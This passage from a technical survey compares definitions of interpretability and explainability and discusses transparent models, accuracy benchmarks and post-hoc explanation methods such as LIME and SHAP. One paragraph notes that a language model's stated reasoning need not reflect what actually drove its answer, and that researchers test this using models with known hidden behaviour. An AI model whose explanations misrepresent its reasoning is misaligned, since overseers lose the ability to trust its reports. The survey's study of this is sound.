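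Physicists have since distinguished interpretability from explainability in a different way. In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) define interpretability as the ability to understand, or approximate, a model's inner workings and how it reaches its output. They define explainability as the ability to connect that understanding with existing knowledge of the subject. For example, astronomers use a short formula, fitted to simulations, to describe how the density of a dark matter halo changes with distance from its centre. They know what each parameter does to the curve, so the formula is interpretable, but it is not fully explainable because they cannot say why the density follows that curve.

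This distinction is useful because it applies equally to formulas that people wrote and to models that a computer trained. It also separates two kinds of knowledge that are easy to confuse, since an engineer may find out exactly which calculation a stroke model performs without knowing whether that calculation makes medical sense.

Gambhir and colleagues say that their definitions follow common usage in AI, but they would surprise many researchers in that field. A model generally cannot be explainable without being interpretable under the physicists' definitions, because one has to understand some part of a model before connecting it with anything. An explainable but uninterpretable model is, in Rudin's terms, an ordinary black box with an explanation attached, which is what Rudin objects to.

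The physicists also count access, published code and documentation as part of interpretability, so by their definition a secret model is uninterpretable, however simple it is. That makes sense for science, where others must be able to check a result, but for a court or a regulator it blurs Rudin's distinction between secrecy and complexity, which need different remedies.

### Interpretability as an equation

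Some researchers have looked for a mathematical definition. Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, start from two routes to an answer. On one route, the model calculates its output, and someone translates that output into the user's terms. On the other, someone translates the inputs into the user's terms, and the user works out the answer. The model is interpretable to that user if both routes always end in the same place. Barbiero and colleagues call this inference equivariance. In symbols,

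τ(m(x)) = h(τ(x)) for every input x,

where m is the model, h is the user's reasoning and τ (the Greek letter tau) is the translation from the model's variables into the user's.

In an example adapted from theirs, a model is given coloured zeros and ones. Its first input is 1 if the digit is a one, its second input is 1 if the digit is red, and its output is 1 if the digit is even. For a black zero, the inputs are (0, 0) and the model outputs 1, meaning "even". A person who is told "not a one, not red" concludes that the digit is a zero and also answers "even". If the person's answer matches the model's for every digit and colour, the model is interpretable to that person.

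Barbiero and colleagues conclude that any function is interpretable in principle, because some translation and some reasoner could make the routes agree, though not every user can be that reasoner. They also conclude that interpretability comes in degrees, since the routes may agree for some inputs and not for others, and that nobody can check the equation case by case for a realistic model. Even a 10 by 10 image of black or white pixels has 2^100 possible versions, or about 1.3 × 10^30.

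Checking a model becomes manageable if its output depends only on a few concepts, such as "red" or "round". Ten yes-or-no concepts give 1,024 (2^10) combinations to check. This helps only if the model recognises each concept in the same cases as the user does, which someone has to establish separately.

The equation has a serious gap as an answer to Lipton because it compares only answers, so it can hold between a model and a person who reason in completely different ways. A radiologist and a neural network that never disagreed about a scan would satisfy it, even if the radiologist had no idea how the network worked. Barbiero and colleagues partly address this in an appendix, where they say full interpretability requires the agreement to extend to the model's structure and parameters, so that it survives when a user changes them.

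The meaning of h is also unclear. If h is the radiologist's own judgment of the scan, then a network that finds cancers the radiologist misses cannot be fully interpretable to that radiologist. If h is the radiologist's prediction of the network's output, the equation expresses much the same idea as forward simulation, which Doshi-Velez and Kim had already proposed as an experiment.

The equation makes one of Lipton's warnings more exact. If someone explains a model with a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate it, then the surrogate has to agree with the model and the user has to agree with the surrogate. A user can understand the surrogate perfectly and still be wrong about the model where the two differ.

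### A definition for each user

In *The Standard Interpretable Model*, Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026) ask researchers to first state premises about what a particular user needs, and no longer rely on one equation for all users. For a user with a fixed vocabulary and limited time, they propose three premises: each concept must mean the same thing in the model as it does to the user, the model's output must depend only on those concepts, and the model must combine them in a way the user can follow.

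Each premise becomes a mathematical condition. For the dependence on concepts, it is

f(z′) = f(z) whenever c(z′) = c(z),

where z and z′ are two inputs, c gives the values of all the concepts and f is the model. If the concepts are "round" and "small", turning a picture of an apple upside down changes neither, so the model must still output "apple". For shared meaning, any change that makes an object redder in the user's eyes must raise the model's score for "red".

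Researchers can test these conditions on existing models. Barbiero and colleagues took a picture of a handwritten digit, made increasingly red copies of it, and had three models that handle both pictures and text rank the copies by redness. The models disagreed with one another in most cases, and their rankings were far from the true order. Two of them could change their answer when the same two pictures appeared in the opposite order.

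A model can also meet one condition and fail another. Barbiero and colleagues studied Steerling-8B, a language model built to work through named concepts. About 33,000 of these concepts have labels supplied in training. The model's predictions depended almost entirely on about 500 of the labeled concepts, so it nearly met the condition on dependence. But 500 concepts are too many for a person to inspect easily, and when the researchers restricted the model to 16, its predictions got worse.

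This repair comes closest to what Lipton asked for, because anyone who states the premises has fixed a definition and can test a model against it. But the disagreement then shifts to which premises to choose. Barbiero and colleagues compare that choice to changing Euclid's postulates, which produces a different geometry, and they leave open whether their three premises are complete. They also say that once someone has chosen the premises, the conditions need no user studies. That is true of the mathematics, but only experiments with people can show how complicated a combination of concepts a physician can follow.

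Two works from the same year judge simple models differently because they start from different premises. In the comparison by Barbiero and colleagues, logistic regression and decision trees fail all three conditions because neither method guarantees that its inputs are concepts the user shares. Gambhir and colleagues suggest that simple linear models and shallow decision trees may be both interpretable and explainable. Both judgments are reasonable, since the inputs to the stroke model, such as age, already have agreed meanings, while the pixels of a brain scan do not. But a buyer told only that a model is "interpretable" would not know which standard it had met.

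### Where mechanistic interpretability belongs

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Researchers look for nameable features in the network's internal values and for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out a step of the calculation. They can test a proposed circuit by changing the values inside it and checking whether the output changes as expected.

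This work falls on both sides of the main division in Lipton's scheme. It takes place after training, like a post-hoc explanation, but it aims at transparency, specifically decomposability, because it tries to give each part a meaning. Lipton allowed for this when he wrote that the division "is not absolute". Success would not make a large model simulatable, because nobody could work through a calculation with millions of features, even if every one had a name.

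Doshi-Velez and Kim classify tests rather than methods, so the level depends on how researchers check a finding. If they measure how much of the network's output a circuit reproduces, the evaluation is functionally-grounded. If they measure whether the circuit helps auditors find more faults, it is application-grounded. Zhou and Danks would ask who can use the result, since a circuit diagram may help an engineer but mean nothing to a patient.

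Researchers use "interpretable" and "explainable" in conflicting ways. In Rudin's usage, mechanistic work on an opaque network produces explanations, because the network was not built to be understood. Gambhir and colleagues consider such work a major part of interpretability, but not all of it, and think it leads to explainability only when someone connects the findings with knowledge of the subject.

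In the 2025 scheme, mechanistic researchers look for τ, the translation between the network's variables and human terms. Barbiero and colleagues give the example of sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that re-express a language model's internal values as combinations of a few features at a time.

The 2026 scheme from Barbiero and colleagues is harsher. They compare more than 20 mechanistic methods and find that none guarantees any of their three conditions, although methods that start from concepts labelled by people partly enforce shared meaning. They argue that the network can still use any information in its internal values, including information that researchers have not described. A circuit may still describe one calculation correctly, even though nothing in the network's design required it to. But researchers have to test each such finding separately, and they may have to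 label and test features again after every release, because a new version of a model may contain different ones.

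## Transparent models, and whether they cost accuracy

Developers can avoid much of this testing by starting with a model that people can read. Simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency are different ways a model can be readable.

### Three forms of transparency

A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time. Rudin gives an example that a training program called CORELS produced from Florida data. It predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

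- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A judge could apply this list from memory. Another of her examples is a points system that predicts arrest within three years of release. Four facts about youth and past arrests add one point each, and being 40 or older subtracts one. A score of 1 means a 50% risk. Each further point adds 1 to the log-odds, so a score of 2 means a 73% risk and a score of 4 means about 95%.

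A nearest-neighbour model, by contrast, keeps all its training cases and predicts the outcome of a new case from the outcomes of the most similar ones. Anyone can understand this procedure, but a model trained on the British stroke data would consist of 358,588 patient records, and nobody could compare a new patient with all of them by hand.

Size can matter more than the type of model. Lipton denies that linear models, rule lists or decision trees are interpretable in themselves, and thinks a compact neural network could be more transparent than an unwieldy rule list. He also distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree with ten levels of yes-or-no questions can contain 1,023 questions, but each prediction uses only ten of them. A doctor could follow such a tree for one patient, but an authority checking the whole tree would have to read 1,024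 paths.

A model is decomposable if someone can state the meaning of each input, parameter and calculation. A decision tree that splits patients by whether their diastolic blood pressure is over 150 meets this standard. Even a logistic regression with only three inputs fails it if a bank has replaced the input names with codes to protect its customers.

Rule lists can fail to be transparent in a less obvious way, because each rule applies only to people who matched none of the earlier rules. Suppose the 150th rule in a medical list predicts survival for patients with high blood pressure. It covers only those who met none of the 149 earlier conditions, and nobody could describe that group in plain words. The list is therefore neither simulatable nor decomposable, even though each rule is easy to read.

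Algorithmic transparency concerns the training program. CORELS has it, because it provably finds the rule list with the lowest value of

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules.

The designer chooses λ, the penalty for each extra rule. If λ is 0.01, a rule is added only if it lowers the error by at least one percentage point. Neither neural networks nor the usual programs for growing decision trees offer such a guarantee. The tree programs choose the best question at each step without looking ahead, so they may use 200 conditions when five would have been as accurate.

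Finding the best small model takes longer. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, tested a program that searches for optimal decision trees. Its trees were much smaller than those from the standard method and only slightly less accurate, but training took about 100 times as long.

### How a readable weight can mislead

A short linear model with plainly named inputs can have all three forms of transparency and still mislead its reader. In Lipton's vaccination example, a model that leaves out age can give vaccination a weight (the parameter that multiplies an input) that makes the vaccine look harmful. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 old people but only 100 of 1,000 young people are vaccinated, and that the vaccine halves the risk of flu, from 20% to 10% for the old and from 2% to 1% for the young. Then 9.1% of vaccinated people catch flu, compared with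 3.8% of unvaccinated people.

A logistic regression whose only input is vaccination gives vaccination a weight of +0.93, which multiplies the odds of flu by 2.5. When age is added as a second input, the weight of vaccination becomes −0.80, which multiplies the odds by 0.45. Both models predict correctly from the inputs they have. If you know only that someone is vaccinated, 9.1% is the right risk to assign. But it would be a mistake to read +0.93 as the effect of vaccinating somebody.

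The misleading weight also depends on who gets vaccinated. If a campaign reached half of each age group and the risks within each group stayed the same, 5.5% of vaccinated and 11% of unvaccinated people would catch flu. The one-input model, retrained on these people, would show vaccination as protective. A reader who knows that age matters can ask for it to be added, but the model doesn't show which other inputs are missing. *FlagGAM* (2026), which presents a way to learn readable rules from tables, warns that such rules may reflect bias, faulty measurement or the way the data were sampled, and that nobody should treat them as causal without checking them against expert knowledge.

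### Additive models and explainable boosting machines

Ordinary logistic regression has another limitation. If age is an input, every extra year adds the same amount to the log-odds, whether the patient is 30 or 90. Generalised additive models, which Hastie and Tibshirani introduced in the 1980s, replace this fixed amount with a curve for each input:

log-odds = b + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

Here b is a constant, and each f is a curve that training fits to the data and that a person can view on a graph. Later versions add a few terms for pairs of inputs, such as f₁₂(x₁, x₂), because the effect of one input may depend on another. A reader can view each pair's term as a map, with colour showing how much each combination of values adds.

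Suppose an additive model that predicts death after stroke has a constant of −2.5. For one patient, the age curve adds 0.8, the severity curve adds 1.1 and the map for age and severity together adds 0.2. The total is −0.4, which corresponds to a risk of about 40%. The physician can see what each input contributed and can read from the age curve what any other age would have contributed. If an additive model for pneumonia patients had learned that asthma lowers their risk, the physician would see a negative number beside "asthma".

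The explainable boosting machine is an additive model that uses boosting, the method behind XGBoost. Boosting adds many small trees one after another, each trained to correct the errors that remain. XGBoost lets a single tree combine several inputs, but the program that trains an explainable boosting machine cycles through the inputs many times, fitting each tree to just one. All the trees for age, for example, can therefore be added up into a single curve. The program then adds terms for the pairs of inputs that would improve the predictions most.

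A neural network can also learn the curves. In *An Interpretable Deep Learning Model for General Insurance Pricing*, Laub, Pho and Wong (2025) give each input, and each chosen pair of inputs, its own small network. A graph of each network's output shows everything it contributes, so nobody has to understand its parameters. The design can also force a curve to be smooth, or never to fall as the input rises, as insurers often require. In tests on artificial and real insurance data, the model predicted more accurately than the other methods in most cases.

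Adding terms for pairs of inputs makes additive models more accurate but harder to read. Thirty inputs form 435 possible pairs. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that even a single map of one pair's effect from an explainable boosting machine can be too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or compare with what is known about the subject. Koike's alternative restricts each map to one simple hill shape. On six datasets, it was about as accurate as additive models without pairs and came close to those with unrestricted pairs.

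Another problem is that the graphs continue where there are no data. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, found curves that bent sharply in such regions, for example in a model of concrete strength. They plot the number of training cases behind each curve so readers can see which parts the data support.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that people should use transparent models for high-stakes decisions instead of opaque ones with explanations attached. She thinks the explanations are unreliable and the opaque models are usually unnecessary.

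Rudin argues that any explanation of a truly opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model in every case would be a readable model that could replace it. If an explanation agrees with the model for 90% of defendants, a judge cannot tell whether the defendant in court is one of the other 10%. An explanation can also agree with the model nearly always while using different inputs. ProPublica journalists fitted a linear model that included race to the output of COMPAS, a secret program for predicting arrests, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through race's correlation with age and criminal history.

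This argument works against surrogates meant to stand in for the whole model, but it does not rule out true statements about part of a model. For example, "COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge" is a faithful and useful explanation, even though it could not replace COMPAS.

Complicated models also give people more chances to make mistakes. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about each defendant. If each entry has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, about 73% of the forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) will contain an error. With three entries, about 3% will. The extra facts don't seem to make the predictions more accurate, since the CORELS list had similar rates of correct and mistaken predictions on data from Broward County, Florida.

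Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for tables of data with meaningful inputs. The American defence research agency DARPA illustrated the supposed conflict with a graph based on no data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box and then explain it. An additive model predicted just as well and won one of the prizes. Rudin also reports that interpreting a model can help make it more accurate. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and correcting the data improved it significantly.

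### The Rashomon set

Why should an accurate transparent model exist at all? Rudin's answer rests on the Rashomon set, named after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. It contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

{ f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε }

where ε is the loss of accuracy that one is willing to accept. A finite dataset cannot single out one best model, so many different ones may fit it about equally well. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, for example, trained four kinds of stroke model, from logistic regression to a neural network, which scored 0.789 to 0.794 on the same test. The more varied the models in the set, the more likely it is that at least one of them is simple.

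Rudin offers this as a reason to expect transparent models in many fields, but she only suspects that large Rashomon sets are common. A large set could also contain no readable models. For example, thousands of image networks may be equally accurate but all opaque.

A large Rashomon set can include transparent models that often disagree with each other. Two models that each predict 70% of defendants correctly can disagree on as many as 60% of them, if they are never wrong about the same defendant. The court can read exactly why one model predicts that a defendant will be arrested, but an equally accurate model might predict the opposite for reasons that are just as readable. Rudin sees this variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. That helps if the experts know which patterns are real, but if they don't, they may choose the model that agrees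 with what they already believe.

### Accuracy on tables of data

Recent comparisons suggest that the best transparent models are usually less accurate than opaque ones on tabular data, though often only slightly. The simplest transparent models can be much less accurate.

The most careful comparison is Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), *TabArena*. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept only the 51 they judged to be realistic prediction tasks. They rated each method with Elo scores, as in chess. A 400-point lead means a method is expected to win ten times for every loss. For each method, they also calculated how much lower the best method's error was on each dataset. The results below are for single models after tuning.

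| Method | Type | Elo | Average cut in error by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|
| CatBoost | Boosted trees | 1475 | 7.8% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1450 | 9.0% |
| Explainable boosting machine | Additive model | 1236 | 15.0% |
| Random forest | Many averaged trees | 1150 | 15.9% |
| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 882 | 31.4% |

The 239-point gap between CatBoost and the explainable boosting machine means that CatBoost should win on about 80% of datasets. The explainable model therefore loses accuracy fairly consistently, but the win rate doesn't measure how much. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error here is 1 minus the AUC, so a 15% cut in error would raise an AUC of 0.85 to about 0.87. By the same measure, XGBoost's error in the British stroke study was 8% lower than logistic regression's. The explainable boosting machine also did better than the random forest, which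 is opaque.

Opaque models have recently become more competitive on small datasets. Erickson and colleagues found that TabPFNv2, a neural network trained in advance to handle tables, was the clear leader on the 33 datasets with no more than 10,000 training cases and 500 inputs.

Additive models did better in other comparisons. Dimitriadis and colleagues tested one on 300 datasets without tuning it. It ranked 11th of 29 methods at predicting quantities and 7th of 32 at predicting categories. But this model includes a term for every pair of inputs, so its rank is better evidence for the accuracy of additive models than for that of models a doctor could check. Dimitriadis and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five opaque methods on 20 datasets.

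Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither method consistently performed better. This supports Rudin less than it seems to, because boosted trees, which are also opaque, generally outperform neural networks on tabular data, according to *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026).

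How much accuracy one gives up for transparency depends heavily on which transparent model one chooses. *XNNTab* (2025) compares methods on seven datasets by their F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.701 and XGBoost 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, but a decision tree, which is also transparent, scored 0.932. Testing only logistic regression on the second dataset would have greatly exaggerated the loss.

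Billa and colleagues compared only transparent methods, testing 16 of them on 216 datasets. The explainable boosting machine came first overall. For predicting quantities, it and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did much better than linear models. For yes-or-no outcomes, the explainable boosting machine had only a slight lead, and most of the others were hard to tell apart. The researchers could not predict from a dataset's size, balance or other features which method would do best on it, so they advise developers to train and test several.

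All of these rankings hold the data fixed, so they cannot measure the benefit that Rudin reports from New York, where people read the model, found faults in the data and retrained the model.

Most of them also test models on cases like those used in training. But Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions of the data from training, using a search program to find regions that were hard to predict from the rest. Their additive model lost less accuracy than LightGBM on 18 of 22 datasets. The median difference was modest, at about 0.12 in R² (a measure of fit where 1 is perfect), and two datasets pulled the average up to 0.25. This is some evidence that smooth curves extend better to unfamiliar cases. However, the test covers new combinations of inputs, not changes in what the inputs mean, such as when a hospital starts treating a group of patients differently.

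Rudin proposes that, for certain high-stakes decisions, the law should forbid an opaque model whenever a transparent one has the same level of performance. The figures from Erickson and colleagues show how much depends on the word "same". If it means exactly equal, companies could usually find an opaque model that scores slightly higher, and the rule would seldom apply. If it allows a difference of 0.01 in AUC, the rule would have required logistic regression for the British stroke patients, where XGBoost led by only 0.009. Someone would have to set that tolerance for each use, according to how serious an extra mistake would be. Rudin's weaker proposal needs no tolerance, because it would only require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate transparent methods were on the same task.

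### Images and language

Additive models work on tables because each column has a stable meaning, which a pixel lacks. If a photographer moves the camera slightly, every pixel changes, although the picture still shows the same cat. Adding terms for pairs of pixels does not help much, because even a small picture of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.3 billion pairs. Language presents a similar problem, because a model that adds up a contribution from each word must give "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" the same score.

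Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in image recognition, but argues that designers can build some transparency into the networks. Her example is a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a picture with parts of its training pictures. It might classify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of sparrows in the training pictures. The network calculates its answer from these similarities, so they are the real basis of its decision. She reported that such networks were about as accurate as the ordinary ones they were built from.

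Even so, only the last step is transparent, in the sense of being decomposable. The features that the comparison layer compares come from an ordinary deep network, which is opaque. A user can see that the network matched two throats, but not whether it matched them by colour, texture or lighting.

No full-scale language model has achieved even partial success of this kind. Even Steerling-8B, which is built around named concepts, relies on too many of them for a person to inspect easily. Gambhir and colleagues describe a general trade-off between interpretability and expressivity, the range of patterns that a model can represent. They classify common language models as neither interpretable nor explainable, and call AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, extremely difficult to interpret.

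Sometimes developers can divide the task. A network could measure the damaged area on a stroke patient's brain scan, and an additive model could combine that measurement with age and severity to predict the risk of death. A radiologist could check the measurement against the scan, and a physician could read the additive model. But the prediction would then miss anything else the network could have learned from the scan that no one thought to have it measure.

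Rudin's proposed ban would therefore have little effect on image and language models, since it applies only where an equally accurate transparent model exists. She wrote that she had not yet found a high-stakes problem that needed a complete black box, but her examples came mostly from health records, criminal justice, energy and credit, where most data come in tables. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) goes further and expresses doubt that a black box is ever necessary for such decisions. That position is hard to defend for software that reads scans or answers medical questions in ordinary language. A hospital that rejects opaque models for this work must leave it to people or accept much less accurate software.

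Her objection to explanations still applies in these fields. A hospital with no transparent alternative has a reason to use an opaque model, but that does not make an explanation of the model any more faithful.

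## Explanations produced after the model is trained

A hospital that cannot replace its scan-reading network with a readable model can still ask for post-hoc explanations of the network's outputs. These don't change the network, so the hospital loses no accuracy, which Lipton counts as an advantage. The common methods explain one output at a time. Some only require querying the model, so an outsider can apply them even when its internals are secret, while others use the model's internal values.

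### Gradients and saliency maps

The simplest method uses the gradient, which lists the rate at which the output changes when each input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. For a picture, a program calculates this rate for every pixel and displays the results as a saliency map, which is brightest where a small change would alter the output most.

A saliency map describes how a model behaves only for images very close to the one being explained, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map. A gradient can also be close to zero for the feature that decided the prediction. In logistic regression, the risk p changes at a rate of p(1 − p) per unit of log-odds, which is 0.25 at a risk of 50% but only about 0.0025 at 99.75%. If a severe stroke has pushed a patient's predicted risk to 99.75%, the gradient for severity will be tiny.

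Integrated Gradients deals with such cases by comparing the input with a baseline, such as an entirely black picture. The program moves in a straight line from the baseline b to the case x and calculates

score of input j = (xⱼ − bⱼ) × (average gradient for input j along the line).

The scores add up to the difference between the model's output for the case and its output for the baseline. Another variant, SmoothGrad, averages the gradients of many slightly noisy copies of the case. None of these methods suits decision trees, because a tree's output changes only in jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

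### Local surrogates: LIME

A complicated model may be nearly linear within a small enough region, and a linear model is easy to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to explain the predictions of any classifier. Their method, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), needs only query access. For a stroke patient, it works like this:

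1. The program makes many altered copies of the patient's record, with slightly different ages, severity scores and so on.
2. It runs the model on every copy and notes the predicted risks.
3. It fits a linear surrogate, g, to those predictions.
4. It reports the inputs with the largest weights in g.

Step 3 is a linear regression, as Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, define it. The program chooses the weights w that minimise

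E[(g(z) − f(z))²], with g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ,

where f is the opaque model, z is an altered copy and E is the average over the copies. If the remaining error is close to zero, the surrogate is faithful to the model in that region. For pictures, the inputs are usually patches of neighbouring pixels, since nobody could make sense of a separate weight for each pixel.

Someone has to choose how far the copies may differ from the original, and the weights can depend heavily on that choice. The weights also depend on which copies are randomly sampled, so two runs on the same patient can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) lists this sampling among the method's sources of uncertainty.

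### Shapley attributions: SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to models in a method called SHAP. Imagine revealing a patient's facts to the model one at a time, in random order, and noting how much the output changes when each fact arrives. The Shapley value of a fact is its average change over all possible orders:

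φⱼ = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set J of inputs that does not contain j. The value v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have this patient's values and the others are unknown. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in J come before j. With 30 inputs there are more than a billion sets, so programs usually estimate the sum from a sample of them.

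The scores for a patient's inputs add up to the difference between the model's output for that patient and its average output. A missing input gets a score of zero. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, that input's score does not fall. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one additive method has all three properties, and many users take this as a reason to prefer that method.

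*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the theorem takes v as given, although the choice of v affects the scores. A program can fill in the unknown inputs from a fixed baseline or from randomly chosen patients. Random filling produces combinations of values that no real patient has, so the scores depend partly on the model's output for impossible patients. The program can instead draw only on patients who share the known values, but then an input that the model ignores can receive a large score, according to work cited in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022).

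### Two models with the same scores

Suppose A and B are two yes-or-no facts about a patient. One model outputs 1 only if both are true, and another outputs 1 if either is true. Both are true of this patient, so the input is (1, 1). The baseline is (0, 0).

In the "A and B" model, revealing A first changes nothing and revealing it second raises the output from 0 to 1, so the average increase is 0.5. In the "A or B" model, revealing A first raises the output from 0 to 1 and revealing it second changes nothing, so the average is again 0.5. B's average is also 0.5 in both models.

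| Result for the patient at (1, 1) | "A and B" | "A or B" |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley score of A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME weight of A, fitted to all four input combinations | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME weight of A, fitted without (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Output after removing A | 0 | 1 |
| Smallest change that gives an output of 0 | Remove A or B | Remove both |

The Shapley scores divide the credit correctly, but a doctor who expected treating A to halve the output would be wrong about both models. LIME can distinguish the models, but only if the user happens to choose a narrow enough region.

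Gradients can also distinguish "and" from "or" if "and" is written as A × B and "or" as A + B − A × B, smooth formulas that match the rules when the inputs are 0 or 1. At (1, 1), the gradient for A is 1 in the first formula and 0 in the second. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along the line from the baseline (0, 0) to (1, 1), which gives A 0.5 in both formulas.

### Counterfactuals and similar cases

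The last row of the table is a counterfactual explanation, which describes a small change to the inputs that would have changed the decision. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024) gives the example of telling a loan applicant that the bank would have approved the loan after at least five years of work. Formally, the program looks for the case x′ that

minimises distance(x, x′), subject to decision(x′) ≠ decision(x).

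The lender doesn't have to reveal how the model works, and the method takes little computation. But someone has to define distance, for example by deciding whether three more years of work is a smaller change than a higher salary. Most programs also search by trial and error, so the close case they find may not be the closest.

A related method, called anchors, looks for a simple rule such that the model almost always makes the same decision on cases that fit the rule and are similar to the one being explained. A lender might report that the model refuses 95% of similar applicants who have less than two years of credit history.

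In explanation by example, a program records the values inside the network for a new case, then finds the training cases that produced the most similar values. If the network groups a tumour with ten malignant ones, a radiologist can compare the scans. Lipton likens this to the way doctors cite case studies, but the radiologist still has to guess which feature of the scans produced the similar values.

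### Explanations in words

Developers can train a second model to write explanations of the first model's decisions. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses moves in a game and another puts the strategy into words. The developers trained the second model to imitate human players' explanations. Its explanations may therefore sound right without describing how the first model chose its moves.

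A large language model can explain its own answers without a second model. If it writes out its reasoning before the answer, that text becomes part of the input it uses to predict the answer, so the reasoning can affect the result. If a user asks for reasons afterwards, the model predicts a likely explanation from the conversation so far. Neither procedure forces the text to mention everything that influenced the answer. Researchers have to test how often these explanations are true, for instance by using models whose hidden behaviour they already know.

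### Faithful and plausible explanations

A plausible explanation convinces people, whether or not it is faithful to the model. Suppose a network classifies X-rays by a watermark in the corner, while a second model, trained on radiologists' reports, explains the classification as "shadow in the lower left lung". If the X-ray contains such a shadow, a radiologist will find the explanation plausible, but it is not faithful, because the network never used the shadow.

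A faithful explanation can also sound wrong. The pneumonia model rated asthma patients as low-risk, so the statement "asthma lowers the predicted risk" is faithful, but a doctor would find it absurd. If developers choose explanations by how much doctors like them, they will discard the one that exposes the model's fault.

An explanation can be faithful without being useful. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) describes an "explanation" that only repeats the prediction, which is perfectly faithful and worthless. Whether an explanation is faithful also depends on how people read it. A Shapley score of 0.5 for feature A is correct as A's share of the credit, but a reader who takes it as a forecast of what will happen without A will be wrong.

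### What attribution scores cannot prove

The example with A and B might be a curiosity that seldom matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problem is general. They consider someone who wants to use an attribution to choose between two descriptions of how a model behaves near a given case, such as "a higher income raises this applicant's score" and "a higher income lowers it". Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

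- The attribution method is complete, meaning that the scores add up to the output minus the average output for the baseline.
- The method is linear, meaning that if a model just adds up a separate contribution from each input, an input's score depends only on its own contribution.
- The input can vary continuously, and the baseline includes values outside the region of interest.
- The model could be any member of a flexible class, which must include functions made of a few straight pieces. Ordinary neural networks meet this condition.

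SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete and linear. For any such method, and any rule for drawing conclusions from its scores,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1.

Specificity is the lowest chance of a correct conclusion among all the models that fit the first description, and sensitivity is the lowest such chance among those that fit the second. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for each, which also adds up to 1, so using the scores is not guaranteed to do better than guessing.

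A model with a single input, income, shows the idea of the proof. Suppose an applicant earns 50,000 and the baseline is a person who earns 20,000. Two models give the applicant a score of 0.5 and the baseline person 0.2. Completeness forces the attribution for income to be 0.3 in both, even if one model's score rises from 0.4 to 0.6 between 45,000 and 55,000 while the other's falls from 0.6 to 0.4. A third model could match the rising one in that range but give the baseline person 0.8, which would make its attribution −0.3. A flexible model can always be changed outside the region of interest to produce any desired attribution. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

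So raising an input with a positive score may not raise the output, and an input with a score of zero may still affect it. Bilodeau and colleagues cite researchers who studied cancer trials and concluded from near-zero Shapley values that some eligibility criteria made no difference to survival. The theorem shows that the scores alone could not support this conclusion, though it may still be true.

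Specificity and sensitivity describe the worst case, which real models might seldom reach, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For one family of simple curves, they proved that the sign of the attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether attributions could be used to tell which way an input pushed the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests were demanding because they concerned single pixels, while people usually read a saliency map by its larger regions.

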